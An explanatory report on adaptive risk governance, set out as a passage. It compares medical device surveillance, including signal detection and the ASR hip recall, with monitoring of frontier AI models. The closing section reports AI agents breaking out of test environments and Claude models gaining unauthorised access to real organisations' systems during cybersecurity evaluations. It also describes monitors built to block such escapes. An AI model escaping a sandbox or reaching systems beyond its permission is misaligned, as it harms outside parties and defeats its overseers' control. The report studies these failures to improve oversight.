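# Can post-market surveillance, incident reporting and stress testing handle unanticipated AI risks?

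## Learning about risks after a technology is in use

Adaptive risk governance consists of rules and institutions designed to detect new risks after a technology is in use and to change in response. Its premise is that the people who approve a product before release will miss some of the ways it can fail. Medical device regulators therefore keep collecting data about implants and monitors after they reach patients. Pilots and airlines report incidents and near misses (events that could have become incidents but did not), and bank supervisors estimate how a severe recession would affect a lender. Researchers have proposed using all three practices for the most capable AI models. Whether they can handle AI risks that nobody anticipated is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "unanticipated" means.

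The case for monitoring a product after release is that testers can only write tests beforehand for failures that someone has thought of. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) makes this point about medicines. A clinical trial follows a fairly small and uniform group of fairly healthy adults, so one could say that the real trial begins when a far larger and more varied population takes the drug.

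General-purpose AI widens the gap. A drug has a stated use, even if doctors depart from it, but a model that writes prose, computer code and legal argument does not, and its customers find uses for it that the company never listed. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) divides the resulting uncertainty into known unknowns, such as how a model will behave in a high-stakes setting, and unknown unknowns, such as an ability that nobody knew the model had. Customers add to the uncertainty when they retrain a model on their own data for a narrow task, which can unintentionally weaken its safety features. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the same authors, names GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek as systems that continued to surprise their developers after release.

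### What a frontier model is, and when it can first do harm

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can be used in many applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these at any given time. The company that trains a model is its developer, and a company that builds it into a service is a deployer. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. A pre-deployment evaluation is a set of tests that the developer or an outside body runs before release. It may include exam questions, simulated tasks and "red-teaming", in which testers act as attackers.

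Medical device regulators call their surveillance "post-market" because most patients encounter a device only after it goes on sale. The term fits AI badly because an agent can affect the outside world as soon as it has tools and a network connection, which can happen during training, in a safety test, or when the developer's own staff use it. Several of the AI agent incidents of 2026 began in developers' own tests and training runs. For an AI model, "in use" therefore has to mean running, whether or not the model is on sale.

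### A loop of five steps

Adaptive governance works as a loop. Someone has to *detect* that something has gone wrong, or nearly has, and *report* it to a person outside the immediate team who can do something about it. An analyst has to *interpret* the reports, mostly by deciding whether a cluster of them is chance or a signal, meaning a pattern that justifies investigation but doesn't prove a cause. A company or regulator then has to *act* on the product by warning its users, restricting it or withdrawing it. Finally, the regulator has to *revise* the rules so that the next product faces a new test.

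Each step can fail even when the others work. McCray and colleagues describe what a busy American doctor had to do before the drug regulator could learn anything: infer from narrow evidence that the drug had caused the patient's problem, doubt a treatment they had chosen, and take the trouble to report it. If most doctors never make that first inference, a regulator will learn little, even with excellent analysts and full power to recall drugs.

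Learning about AI risks depends heavily on reporting because, as Stanford HAI notes, private companies hold most of the information about how their systems perform after release. Gailmard and colleagues list what the designer of a reporting system must decide: which events count, what a report must contain, who must file it and how soon, who may see it, and what penalties or protections apply. Current reporting laws for frontier AI differ on these points.

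Medical device surveillance mainly serves the detection, reporting and interpretation steps. It can give a regulator grounds for a recall, but changing the approval rules is a separate, slower process. Aviation incident reporting covers reporting and interpretation, including for near misses, and leads to rule changes more directly because investigators address recommendations to the bodies that write the rules. Bank stress testing uses hypothetical scenarios and has no detection step. A supervisor specifies a scenario, the bank or the supervisor calculates the losses, and the supervisor can then require the bank to hold more capital. Stress testing can therefore prompt action before the first accident, but it takes account of real accidents only if someone includes them in a later scenario.

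### Late knowledge and rules that can change

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge gave the standard account of the problem of late knowledge, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they do know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*), because firms have invested and customers have arranged their lives around the product.

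Genus and Stirling complain that writers on innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but engage little with the rest of his work, which included remedies. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct, keeping several options open, preferring designs that tolerate error, and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. For instance, a system of many small production units is easier to change than one with a few very large units. These remedies preserve people's ability to fix problems, while a reporting system only helps them learn about problems sooner. A regulator who learns early about a fault in a technology that whole industries already depend on will still find it hard to correct.

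*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and treats the dilemma as a real tension that regulators have often managed. They did well where the technology was new but the mechanism of harm was familiar, because a novel engine, for example, still emits pollutants whose effects chemists understand. They also did well in civil aviation and, the article argues, in nuclear power. Nobody could calculate those risks reliably, but competent organisations ran the systems, engineers built in several layers of protection, and there was no serious opposition to strict safety. Regulators struggled where the mechanism of harm was itself a discovery, and where the technology was diffuse and hard to define, as the article considers AI to be. That description seems half right for frontier models, which came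 later. A few developers train them in a few very large facilities, which looks more like aviation, but deployers and users then use them in many scattered ways.

If knowledge about risks will arrive late, a legislature can commit in advance to reopening the rules. McCray and colleagues call this planned adaptation, while *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*, a report on a 2016 conference, uses the term planned adaptive regulation. McCray and colleagues require a prior commitment to review the policy afresh and a systematic effort to gather new facts for that review. They examined 32 US federal initiatives, most of them in environment, health and safety, and found five that qualified. They excluded over half because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out, or because the initiatives changed nothing of substance. A few agencies had changed rules without collecting evidence on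 how the rules worked, while others had collected evidence but changed nothing. The highway safety agency produced a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but staff told the researchers they knew of no case in which those studies had been used to adjust the rules.

The survey was exploratory, and its cases came partly from asking around, so five in 32 is not a reliable estimate of how common planned adaptation is. Later work suggests a similar pattern, however. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, note that every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules and that progress has been slow. They attribute this partly to how the reviews are organized. In almost every federal review, the agency that wrote a rule has assessed that rule alone, focusing on its relevance and cost, and such reviews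 teach little about what works across many rules and agencies.

Of the programmes that did qualify, some revise on a schedule and others after an event. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air-quality standards every five years. The agency has often run late, and it began several reviews only after being sued, but the schedule still had large effects. The standard for airborne particles first targeted visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5, as studies linked the harm to smaller particles. Knowing that another review was coming also gave Congress a reason to fund research, and it added money for a ten-year programme to inform the next decisions.

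In air safety, events rather than a schedule prompt reviews. The National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress made independent of the transport department in 1975, keeps investigators ready to go to civil aviation accidents and sends its findings to regulators as recommendations. McCray and colleagues cite a congressional report that counted well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, more than 80 per cent of which were implemented. Investigating events uncovers causes that no review committee would have put on its agenda, but it can start only after someone has been harmed or nearly harmed. Scheduled reviews suit harms that build up slowly and never produce a crash.

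Both kinds of revision make rules less stable, and it is awkward to punish a firm for breaking a rule that may disappear next year. Officials with thin budgets also told McCray and colleagues that they could not afford to re-examine old rules while they had new ones to write. In the cases the survey found, the pressure to adapt came from outside the agency. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) favours open-ended standards, which leave the regulator discretion, over detailed rules that try to foresee every contingency. This partly solves the problem because such standards need less rewriting, but it also makes it less clear to companies what will count as a breach.

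### Three kinds of surprise

The word "unanticipated" covers at least three situations, and a method that catches one may be blind to another.

The mildest kind of surprise is a known hazard that occurs at an unexpected rate. Ladder makers know that people fall off ladders. If people fall off one model five times as often as the rest, nobody needs a new idea to understand the problem. They only need to count the falls and divide by the number of ladders in use. Gailmard and colleagues cite a similar case in AI, from 2024 research on legal research tools whose makers claimed that they were free of "hallucinations", meaning statements that a model makes up. The tools hallucinated at high rates. Lawyers already knew that models hallucinate, so the surprise was how often these tools did it.

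A familiar harm can also arise by an unexpected route. House fires are common, but few people would suspect a glass paperweight that focuses sunlight onto a curtain. Counting fires would not reveal this cause, so someone has to examine a particular fire closely and record what they find, including details that seem irrelevant. Los Angeles smog, which Arie Haagen-Smit traced to car emissions in the 1950s, is a larger example. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, such newly discovered mechanisms predict delay and conflict better than new technology itself does, because honest scientific doubt about the mechanism mixes with lobbying by those who profit from the product.

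The hardest case is a kind of harm that nobody has named yet. Suppose a wristband scores its wearer's sleep each morning, and some wearers begin to lie awake worrying about the score. No list of hazards would have included this before such scores existed. The line between a new harm and a new cause of insomnia is blurred, but the practical test is whether the reporting form has a suitable category for the event. A clerk with fixed categories would file these complaints under "insomnia" or "other", and the pattern would stay hidden. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) warns that abilities that emerge after release may create incident types nobody anticipated, and that harms may take many forms because the same model can be used in so many fields.

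### Two kinds of speed

"Fast-moving" is also ambiguous. It can mean that capabilities change between one revision of the rules and the next. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary, notes that new models arrive every few months and can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. At one every six months, ten models would come out between two of the EPA's five-yearly reviews, if the EPA kept to schedule. The frontier models that Bommasani and colleagues listed as of March 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were all well behind the frontier by autumn 2026. Bommasani and colleagues expect this kind of change in their report. They ask policymakers to provide for changing the thresholds that decide which models a rule covers, and for replacing the measure itself if necessary. For example, a rule that applies above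 a certain amount of training computation may need a higher threshold, or computation may turn out to be the wrong thing to measure.

The phrase can also mean that a single event runs its course in hours or less. The AI Frontiers commentary compares AI with financial markets, where a firm can lose millions in seconds, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* warns that an abrupt change in one system's behaviour can spread quickly to connected systems. In such cases, the important delay is the detection lag, the time between an event and its discovery by someone able to act on it. Reviewing rules more often would not shorten this lag. Whoever is going to stop the event needs the authority and the technical means beforehand, though an emergency stop does not fix a rule that legislators wrote for last year's models.

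Short events are also a problem because a scheme that learns from AI incidents works only if the early incidents are small or slow enough for people to recover from them and change the rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concedes a similar condition for pollution. Regulation that lags behind pollution and later catches up succeeds only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

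## How medical device surveillance finds hidden defects

Medical device regulators learn about failures through passive and active surveillance. In passive surveillance, they wait for hospitals, companies and patients to send in reports. In active surveillance, someone searches records of use for problems, including ones nobody has reported. The main US reporting system is passive, and it collects an enormous number of reports but doesn't show how often devices fail. Joint replacement registries are active. Each covers only a narrow class of products but does provide a failure rate, and such rates exposed a defective hip implant in the 2000s.

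### One report's route through the US system

Suppose a surgeon screws a metal plate to a broken thigh bone, and four months later the plate snaps and the patient needs a second operation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats this as a serious injury that a device may have caused. Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the hospital must report the injury to the manufacturer within 10 work days of learning about it. The hospital has to inform the FDA only if the patient died or if it does not know who made the plate. The manufacturer must then report to the FDA within 30 calendar days of becoming aware of the event. If both take all the time allowed, the FDA receives the report about six weeks after the hospital learned of the injury. The manufacturer's limit drops to 5 work days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the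 public, or if the FDA has designated that kind of event for fast reporting.

The legal threshold for reporting an event is lower for manufacturers than for hospitals. If the surgeon spots a crack and replaces the plate before it harms anyone, the event is a near miss. A manufacturer that hears of a near miss must report it if the same malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury next time. The hospital has no duty to report it to anyone, so the manufacturer may never hear of it. The rules for hospitals also don't cover doctors' own offices. Manufacturers must keep a file of complaints, including spoken ones, and judge whether each one is reportable, so the company with the most to lose from a report often makes the first decision about whether to file it.

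The FDA stores the reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, each entry names the device and its manufacturer, gives the dates, classifies the event as a death, injury or malfunction, and includes a written account of what happened and any comments from the manufacturer. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* states that the agency receives over two million reports a year and reviews all of them. It also warns that a report does not prove that the device caused the event, and that the reports alone cannot show how common an event is. People fail to report many events, and the FDA does not know how often doctors and patients use each device, which is the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

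The later steps have no fixed timetable. If reviewers see a pattern in the reports, they can ask the manufacturer for more information or order it to run a follow-up study of patients who have the device. Unlike the reports, such a study covers a known number of patients. If the evidence is bad enough, the manufacturer recalls the device, usually without being ordered to. A recall can correct a product without taking it off the market. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a running list of device news, includes both removals and "corrections", such as new instructions for a GE HealthCare patient-monitoring system. The process can be quick once a company has accepted that there is a fault. On 27 August 2026, for example, the FDA issued an early alert about a device for placing acidity sensors in the gullet, and it listed the device's recall on 15 September.

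### Screening the reports for a signal

A reviewer who reads reports one at a time will not notice that one make of plate breaks more than the others. Analysts therefore use disproportionality analysis, which tests whether one type of event makes up a larger share of the reports about a product than of the reports about similar products. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). In an invented example for the bone plate, the database holds 400 reports about it, of which 40 describe a plate fracture, and 10,000 reports about comparable plates, of which 200 describe a plate fracture.

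| | Fracture reports | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This plate | a = 40 | b = 360 | a + b = 400 |
| Comparable plates | c = 200 | d = 9,800 | c + d = 10,000 |

PRR = (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d)) = (40/400) / (200/10,000) = 0.10 / 0.02 = 5

Fractures make up 10 per cent of the reports about this plate and 2 per cent of the reports about comparable plates. At the lower rate, this plate's 400 reports would have included about 8 fractures instead of 40.

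The usual thresholds for calling such a result a signal come from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001), which used the British database of suspected drug reactions. They are at least 3 cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts in the table depart from those expected if the product made no difference, and chance alone produces a value above 4 a little less than one time in twenty. The plate's chi-squared value is about 109, so it passes easily. The minimum of three cases prevents a single odd report about a rarely mentioned product from counting as a signal. Drug researchers still use these thresholds. For example, *Signal mining of botulinum toxin type A adverse events* applies them alongside the reporting odds ratio, a close relative of the PRR that divides a/b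 by c/d and is about 5.4 for the plate.

A signal is only a reason to look further. Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70 per cent were known side effects, and 13 per cent probably came from the patients' underlying illness. The other 17 per cent, about 80 signals, needed investigation. Finding so many known side effects is reassuring, because the method had no information about which ones were known. But the researchers had picked the new drugs with the most reports, so the method may not work as well for products with few reports.

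Unlike a simple count, the PRR stays the same if doctors report only a tenth of all events, provided they report a tenth for every product and every type of event. Under-reporting distorts the ratio only when reporting is uneven, for instance when news coverage of breakages in one make of plate prompts surgeons to report every plate of that make that breaks.

The method still depends on how reports were coded before the analysis began. Each report needs a code for the type of event, and the clerks have to use the codes consistently. If they file 30 of the 40 fractures under "pain" or "other", only 10 remain, the PRR falls to 1.25, and the signal disappears. A failure that has no code cannot enter the table. Codes also change. In May 2026 the FDA announced that it would stop supporting some event codes while moving to a new database, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note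 by the law firm Morgan Lewis. An analyst who compares reports from before and after such a change has to work out how events that had the old codes are now coded.

The method also needs a comparison group without the same fault. If every plate on the market uses the same brittle alloy, fractures make up a similar share of the reports about each of them, and the PRR stays near 1. The ratio also stays near 1 if one plate breaks, loosens and causes infection ten times as often as its rivals. It will attract many more reports, but fractures will make up the same share of them. To detect a plate like that, the analyst needs to know how many plates surgeons have implanted, and MAUDE does not contain that number.

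### The ASR hip

The Articular Surface Replacement, or ASR, was a hip implant with a metal ball in a metal cup, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy. Hips with a plastic cup had been common since the late 1950s and did well for ten years. But *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs* reports that after about 15 years the plastic often broke down into debris that inflamed the tissue and loosened the implant, so younger patients could expect several operations. Metal-on-metal implants were expected to wear less and dislocate less often. DePuy sold the ASR both as a total hip replacement and for "resurfacing", in which the surgeon preserves more of the thigh bone by capping the top of it.

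Surgeons began implanting the ASR artificial hip in July 2003. In some patients, its two metal surfaces wore against each other and shed tiny particles of cobalt and chromium. *Framing the failure of medical implants* describes people with unexplained pain who were found to have high levels of metal in their blood. Researchers linked the two metals to inflammation around the joint, and blood tests showed that a hip could be failing even when the patient felt no pain.

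The checks before sale had not found this, and an ordinary clinical trial might well have missed it too. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* notes that device trials are small, a weakness they share with drug trials. Within five years, about 11 per cent of patients with an ASR resurfacing hip needed a revision, an operation to replace or repair the implant, compared with 4 per cent of patients with other resurfacing hips. A trial with 100 patients in each group would have had to run for five years to find about 11 revisions against 4, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance.

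Australia had a better source of evidence. The Australian Orthopaedic Association began a joint replacement registry in 1999 that covered the whole country from 2002. *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement*, an analysis of 12,093 operations in the registry, explains that every hospital that replaces joints contributes its data. The registry compares these data with records that the health departments collect separately, so it misses very few hip operations. Participation is voluntary, but *Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?* reports that all surgeons and hospitals take part.

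According to the timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants*, the Australian registry reported high revision rates for the ASR in 2007 and again in 2008, and the British registry followed in 2009. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* dates the first Australian findings to 2005. That date looks like a mistake, because the paper credits the same findings with a five-year revision rate, which nobody could have calculated by 2005 for a hip introduced in 2003. The five-year rate was 10.9 per cent for ASR resurfacing (95 per cent confidence interval 8.7 to 13.6), compared with 4 per cent for all other resurfacing hips (3.7 to 4.5).

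DePuy recalled the ASR in August 2010, and *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty* attributes the recall to the revision rates from the two registries. By then, about 93,000 patients worldwide had received the implant, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. Going by these dates, it took about four years to detect the problem and another three to act on it. The second delay is in some ways more troubling, because the evidence was already public. A recall also does little for patients who already have the implant, beyond prompting blood tests and perhaps another operation.

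### Why a denominator made the difference

It would have been hard to discover the same thing from voluntary reports. A surgeon who revises a painful hip four years after the first operation sees nothing strange, because some resurfaced hips always fail. The surgeon might see two or three ASR failures in a year. To file a report, they would have to suspect the implant rather than their own technique or the patient's bones. Even if hundreds of surgeons filed reports, an analyst couldn't tell from the reports alone whether the hip was failing often or was just widely used.

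The registry avoided each of these obstacles. Surgeons routinely recorded every operation, so nobody had to suspect a defect first. The analysts knew how many ASR hips surgeons had put in and how long each had lasted, and they could compare them with other hips used for the same procedure. A revision is also an unusually clear outcome, because it takes place in a hospital on a known date and surgeons largely agree on whether one happened.

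But the registry showed only that the ASR failed too often. To find out why, doctors had to run blood tests and examine individual patients closely, which revealed that a known problem had an unfamiliar cause. A registry also contains only the outcomes that its founders chose to record. A patient with high cobalt levels and no pain counted as a success until a surgeon operated again.

Registries also take money and time. The Australian government had funded the registry since 1999, and in 2009 parliament passed a law to recover the cost from the orthopaedic industry. Gailmard and colleagues class adverse event reporting as passive surveillance and point out that active monitoring needs upfront investment, which agencies with tight budgets tend to put off. No country is likely to build a registry for every type of device.

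Health records allow a cheaper form of active surveillance because hospitals and insurers already keep them. An analyst could count emergency admissions over a year among everyone who received a given infusion pump, and compare them with admissions among patients who had a different pump. This works only if the records identify the exact model of the device and the harm sends patients back to a doctor who records it. The two groups of patients may also differ. If a hospital gives the newer pump to its sickest patients, that pump will look more dangerous than it is. Registries have the same problem, but can reduce it by recording each patient's age and diagnosis at the time of the operation.

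### Reports that never arrive, or arrive late

Surveys give some idea of how much passive surveillance misses. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled studies of health professionals and found that about 45 per cent had encountered an adverse event involving a device, while about 17 per cent had ever reported one. These figures don't give a reporting rate, because they count people rather than events and come from overlapping but different sets of studies. The results also varied widely between studies. Still, if anything like this holds generally, many of the people best placed to report a fault have seen one and not reported it.

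From 1999 to April 2019, the FDA also received reports that the public could not see. Its Alternative Summary Reporting programme let manufacturers file summaries in place of individual reports, and the reports filed this way never went into MAUDE. The FDA released millions of them when it closed the programme, according to Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*, a trade press report, and it now keeps them in separate files. While the programme ran, a surgeon who searched MAUDE for a device could find a short list of problems and wrongly conclude that the device had few. Any PRR calculated from the public data was also unreliable, because nobody outside the agency knew which rows of the table were incomplete. A newer scheme lets eligible manufacturers report malfunctions in quarterly summaries.

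Manufacturers also file late. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. They compared the date on which the manufacturer said it had learned of each event with the date on which its report arrived. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises the results:

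| Time from manufacturer's notice to FDA receipt | Reports | Share of 4,432,548 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The summary's headline figure of over 1.2 million reports not submitted within the deadline evidently includes reports with missing or invalid dates. Known late reports number 600,497, about 13.5 per cent of the total, and 1,004 of them concerned deaths. Two thirds of the known late reports took more than 180 days to arrive. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 per cent of those about the highest-risk class of devices were late, compared with 6.9 per cent for the lowest-risk class.

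Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. This is mildly encouraging, because a regulator could make a large difference by pursuing a few companies. The study cannot show why the reports were late or whether the delays harmed anyone, and it relies on the manufacturers' own dates. It also measures delay from when the manufacturer learned of the event, which leaves out the earlier part of the detection lag, when only the patient or the hospital knew.

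Faster publication will not fix late reporting by manufacturers. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single database for all its products, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports as they come in. The agency planned to replace MAUDE with it in May, but *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), dated mid-July, still used MAUDE and described it as updated monthly. The new system should make patterns easier for outsiders to find. But as Morgan Lewis notes, companies' duties to submit reports stay the same, so if a manufacturer holds back a report for six months, the public will still see it six months late.

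### Software that keeps running

Diagnostic software that starts misreading scans can be harder to notice than a snapped bone plate, because it carries on producing results that look normal. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a reporting system developed around physical devices could cope with such failures. They searched MAUDE for reports about AI-enabled devices, whose software uses machine learning. For 823 devices, they found 943 reports between 2010 and 2023, an average of little more than one per device. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, an earlier study, found even fewer, with 215 reports about stand-alone medical software among 5.1 million in MAUDE for 2015 to 2019, though this leaves out software built into other machines.

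Of the 943 reports, 63 per cent concern two products, a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor (275). The four most reported product codes account for 82 per cent. Babic and colleagues write that over 98 per cent of reports concern fewer than five devices, against about 85 per cent for devices without AI, but their own table does not support this. The reports are concentrated, then, but may not be unusually so. The two most reported products are not necessarily bad ones. Babic and colleagues suggest that their makers may just be more diligent about reporting, and nobody can tell without knowing how much each product is used.

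The small number of reports could be good news, because much AI software only helps a doctor to interpret an image, and the doctor may catch its mistakes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2 per cent of AI-enabled devices cleared up to July 2023 and recalls for 5.8 per cent, both lower than the rates for other devices that took the same route to market. But more devices had recalls than had reports, so the manufacturers of at least some recalled devices must have learned of the fault in another way.

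The contents of the reports also give reason to doubt that their number and type show which devices are most dangerous. MAUDE contained two deaths linked to AI-enabled devices, both involving the glucose monitor, and neither written account gave a reason to blame it. Heart-scan software from the company HeartFlow had an injury report after a patient with chest pain turned out to have had a false negative result, which the company traced to a human analyst's error. A remote monitoring platform would rank near the bottom, with only two reports, both classed as malfunctions, but in each one the system had failed to send an emergency alert.

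Many reports also lack basic facts. The date of the event is missing from 32 per cent of the AI reports, compared with 21.9 per cent of reports on devices in general, and the location is missing from all the AI reports. Location matters more for AI than for a device such as a bone plate, because software that works in one hospital can perform badly in another with different patients.

Better form-filling would still miss many AI errors, because they do not show up in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80 per cent. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program has not necessarily failed, since its estimate left a 20 per cent chance of that. But if it gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is plainly wrong. Only someone with all 100 results can see the fault,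 so none of the doctors involved has seen anything worth reporting.

Errors of this kind can also develop after approval, even if nobody changes the software. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, so that a program trained on obese younger men is now assessing thinner, older ones. In concept drift, the relationship between symptoms and disease changes, as when a hospital moves a tool from general admissions to intensive care. A gradual decline has no event date to put on a report form. It also may not meet the reporting threshold, because a manufacturer must report a malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury. The coding of device problems is also coarse. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* uses 27 top-level categories, only one of which covers software, whether conventional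 or AI. If a program is merely useless, doctors will probably ignore it and report nothing.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA a quarterly update disclosing significant changes to the training data and the conditions of use. Manufacturers would also test whether similar patients get similar results, which no report about a single patient can show. This would be an improvement, but it depends a good deal on the manufacturer. Babic and colleagues concede that a device's patient population can change without the company noticing, and the record on late reports gives little reason to expect that manufacturers would reliably meet another filing duty.

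The ASR case suggests going further and checking the software's predictions against what later happened to every patient, as the Australian registry did with hips. Software can log each use automatically, which provides the denominator for an error rate. Outcomes are harder to get because the company has the predictions, the hospital has the records of who had the disease, and someone has to join the two. Programs that write text are also difficult to check, because a summary of a patient's notes, for example, has no single correct version to score it against. General-purpose models have the same problem. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments.

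## Monitoring frontier AI after training and release

Most people use frontier models over the internet, and the models run on computers owned by the developer or a cloud company, so the developer can record every use as it happens. The maker of a hip implant never could. A filter can also stop an answer before the user sees it, whereas a hospital may take 10 work days to tell a manufacturer about a broken bone plate. But someone still has to recognise a failure in the records, and much of what goes wrong looks like ordinary use.

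### Five chances to notice a failure

Suppose a software company builds a bookkeeping assistant on a frontier model. A client asks the assistant to tidy up some accounts, and it deletes a year of unpaid invoices. Somebody might discover the deletion at any of five points.

The earliest monitoring is done by automated filters during the conversation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers, programs trained to sort text into categories, that screen what users type and what the model produces. The software usually decides by itself, without a person seeing the data. It recognises only the kinds of content its makers prepared it for, such as instructions for building a weapon, and has no information about what happens afterwards. A request to tidy some accounts contains nothing forbidden, so it passes. Some filters also check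 what an agent is about to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one for test environments. If the agent tries to break out or unexpectedly gains internet access, this filter blocks its next step, ends the task and alerts a person, but it would not stop the agent from deleting invoices.

Flagged sessions go to slower classifiers that use more computing power, and the developer's staff check the alerts. This review covers only sessions that the filter flags, so it misses the invoices. It also depends on people who see a great many false alarms and may dismiss real ones. Anthropic reports a similar problem from training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

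The developer can also periodically search its stored logs across many sessions, which may reveal a pattern that no single session shows, such as a sudden rise in bulk deletions. But someone has to think of looking for bulk deletions, and the log may record the command but not whether the client wanted it, which only the software company and its client know. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a general problem that developers do not know how customers use a model unless the deployer monitors that use and passes the information on. The report draws on three workshops with over 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. This evidence shows what practitioners find difficult, but not how many failures go undetected because of each difficulty.

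The client will probably notice the missing invoices and complain to the software company, which may restore a backup and never tell the developer. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback, or answer them only when they are unhappy. People who never used the system, such as someone whose job application it rejected, may not know they have anything to complain about. Sidhu and colleagues looked for monitoring practices in the published safety frameworks of 11 AI companies. Six clearly described a channel for reports, and only two, Microsoft and NVIDIA, clearly described a way to track their models' use or output downstream. The companies may do more than they publish.

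Outside researchers work from their own tests of the model, press reports and public incident databases. They may ask questions the developer has not thought of, but they normally cannot see the logs, and would learn about the invoices only if the client told a journalist or submitted a report. Their sources also favour dramatic events that the English-language press covers, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

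Even after someone notices a failure, its cause may be hard to establish. Participants at a separate NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that ordinary network and computer monitoring may not capture an agent's unauthorised actions, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The records an investigator needs may belong to a vendor, and rerunning the task may not reproduce the failure, because a model can respond differently to the same request. The participants wanted contracts to specify who must keep evidence and hand it over.

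### How much automated monitors miss

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to measure how well automated monitoring works. It uses hundreds of thousands of incident records from Microsoft's generative AI services, covering June 2020 to February 2024, and the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services. Most of these incidents are service faults, such as slow responses or failed deployments.

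| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people, such as engineers and customers | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate (undisclosed unit) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The monitors for generative AI missed more problems and also raised more false alarms, so making them more sensitive would not have been a simple remedy. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to immaturity, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview and many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The gap may have narrowed since 2024.

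Automated monitors caught the other 61.7 per cent of recorded failures, but their share of all failures is unknown. If another 50 incidents had gone unnoticed for every 100 in the records, that share would have been about 41 per cent. Service faults are also unusually easy to notice, because a customer whose request fails knows it at once. Of the severe incidents that the researchers read closely, 14.5 per cent involved bad output from the model, and users often found these. A wrong answer that looks right may not prompt an alarm or a complaint. The study is good evidence that developers need a channel for human reports, but it doesn't show what share of safety failures developers miss.

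### Six runs in 141,006

A developer that keeps complete logs knows the total number of uses against which to measure incidents, a figure the FDA lacks for medical devices. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

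Rate = 6 / 141,006 ≈ 4.3 per 100,000 runs

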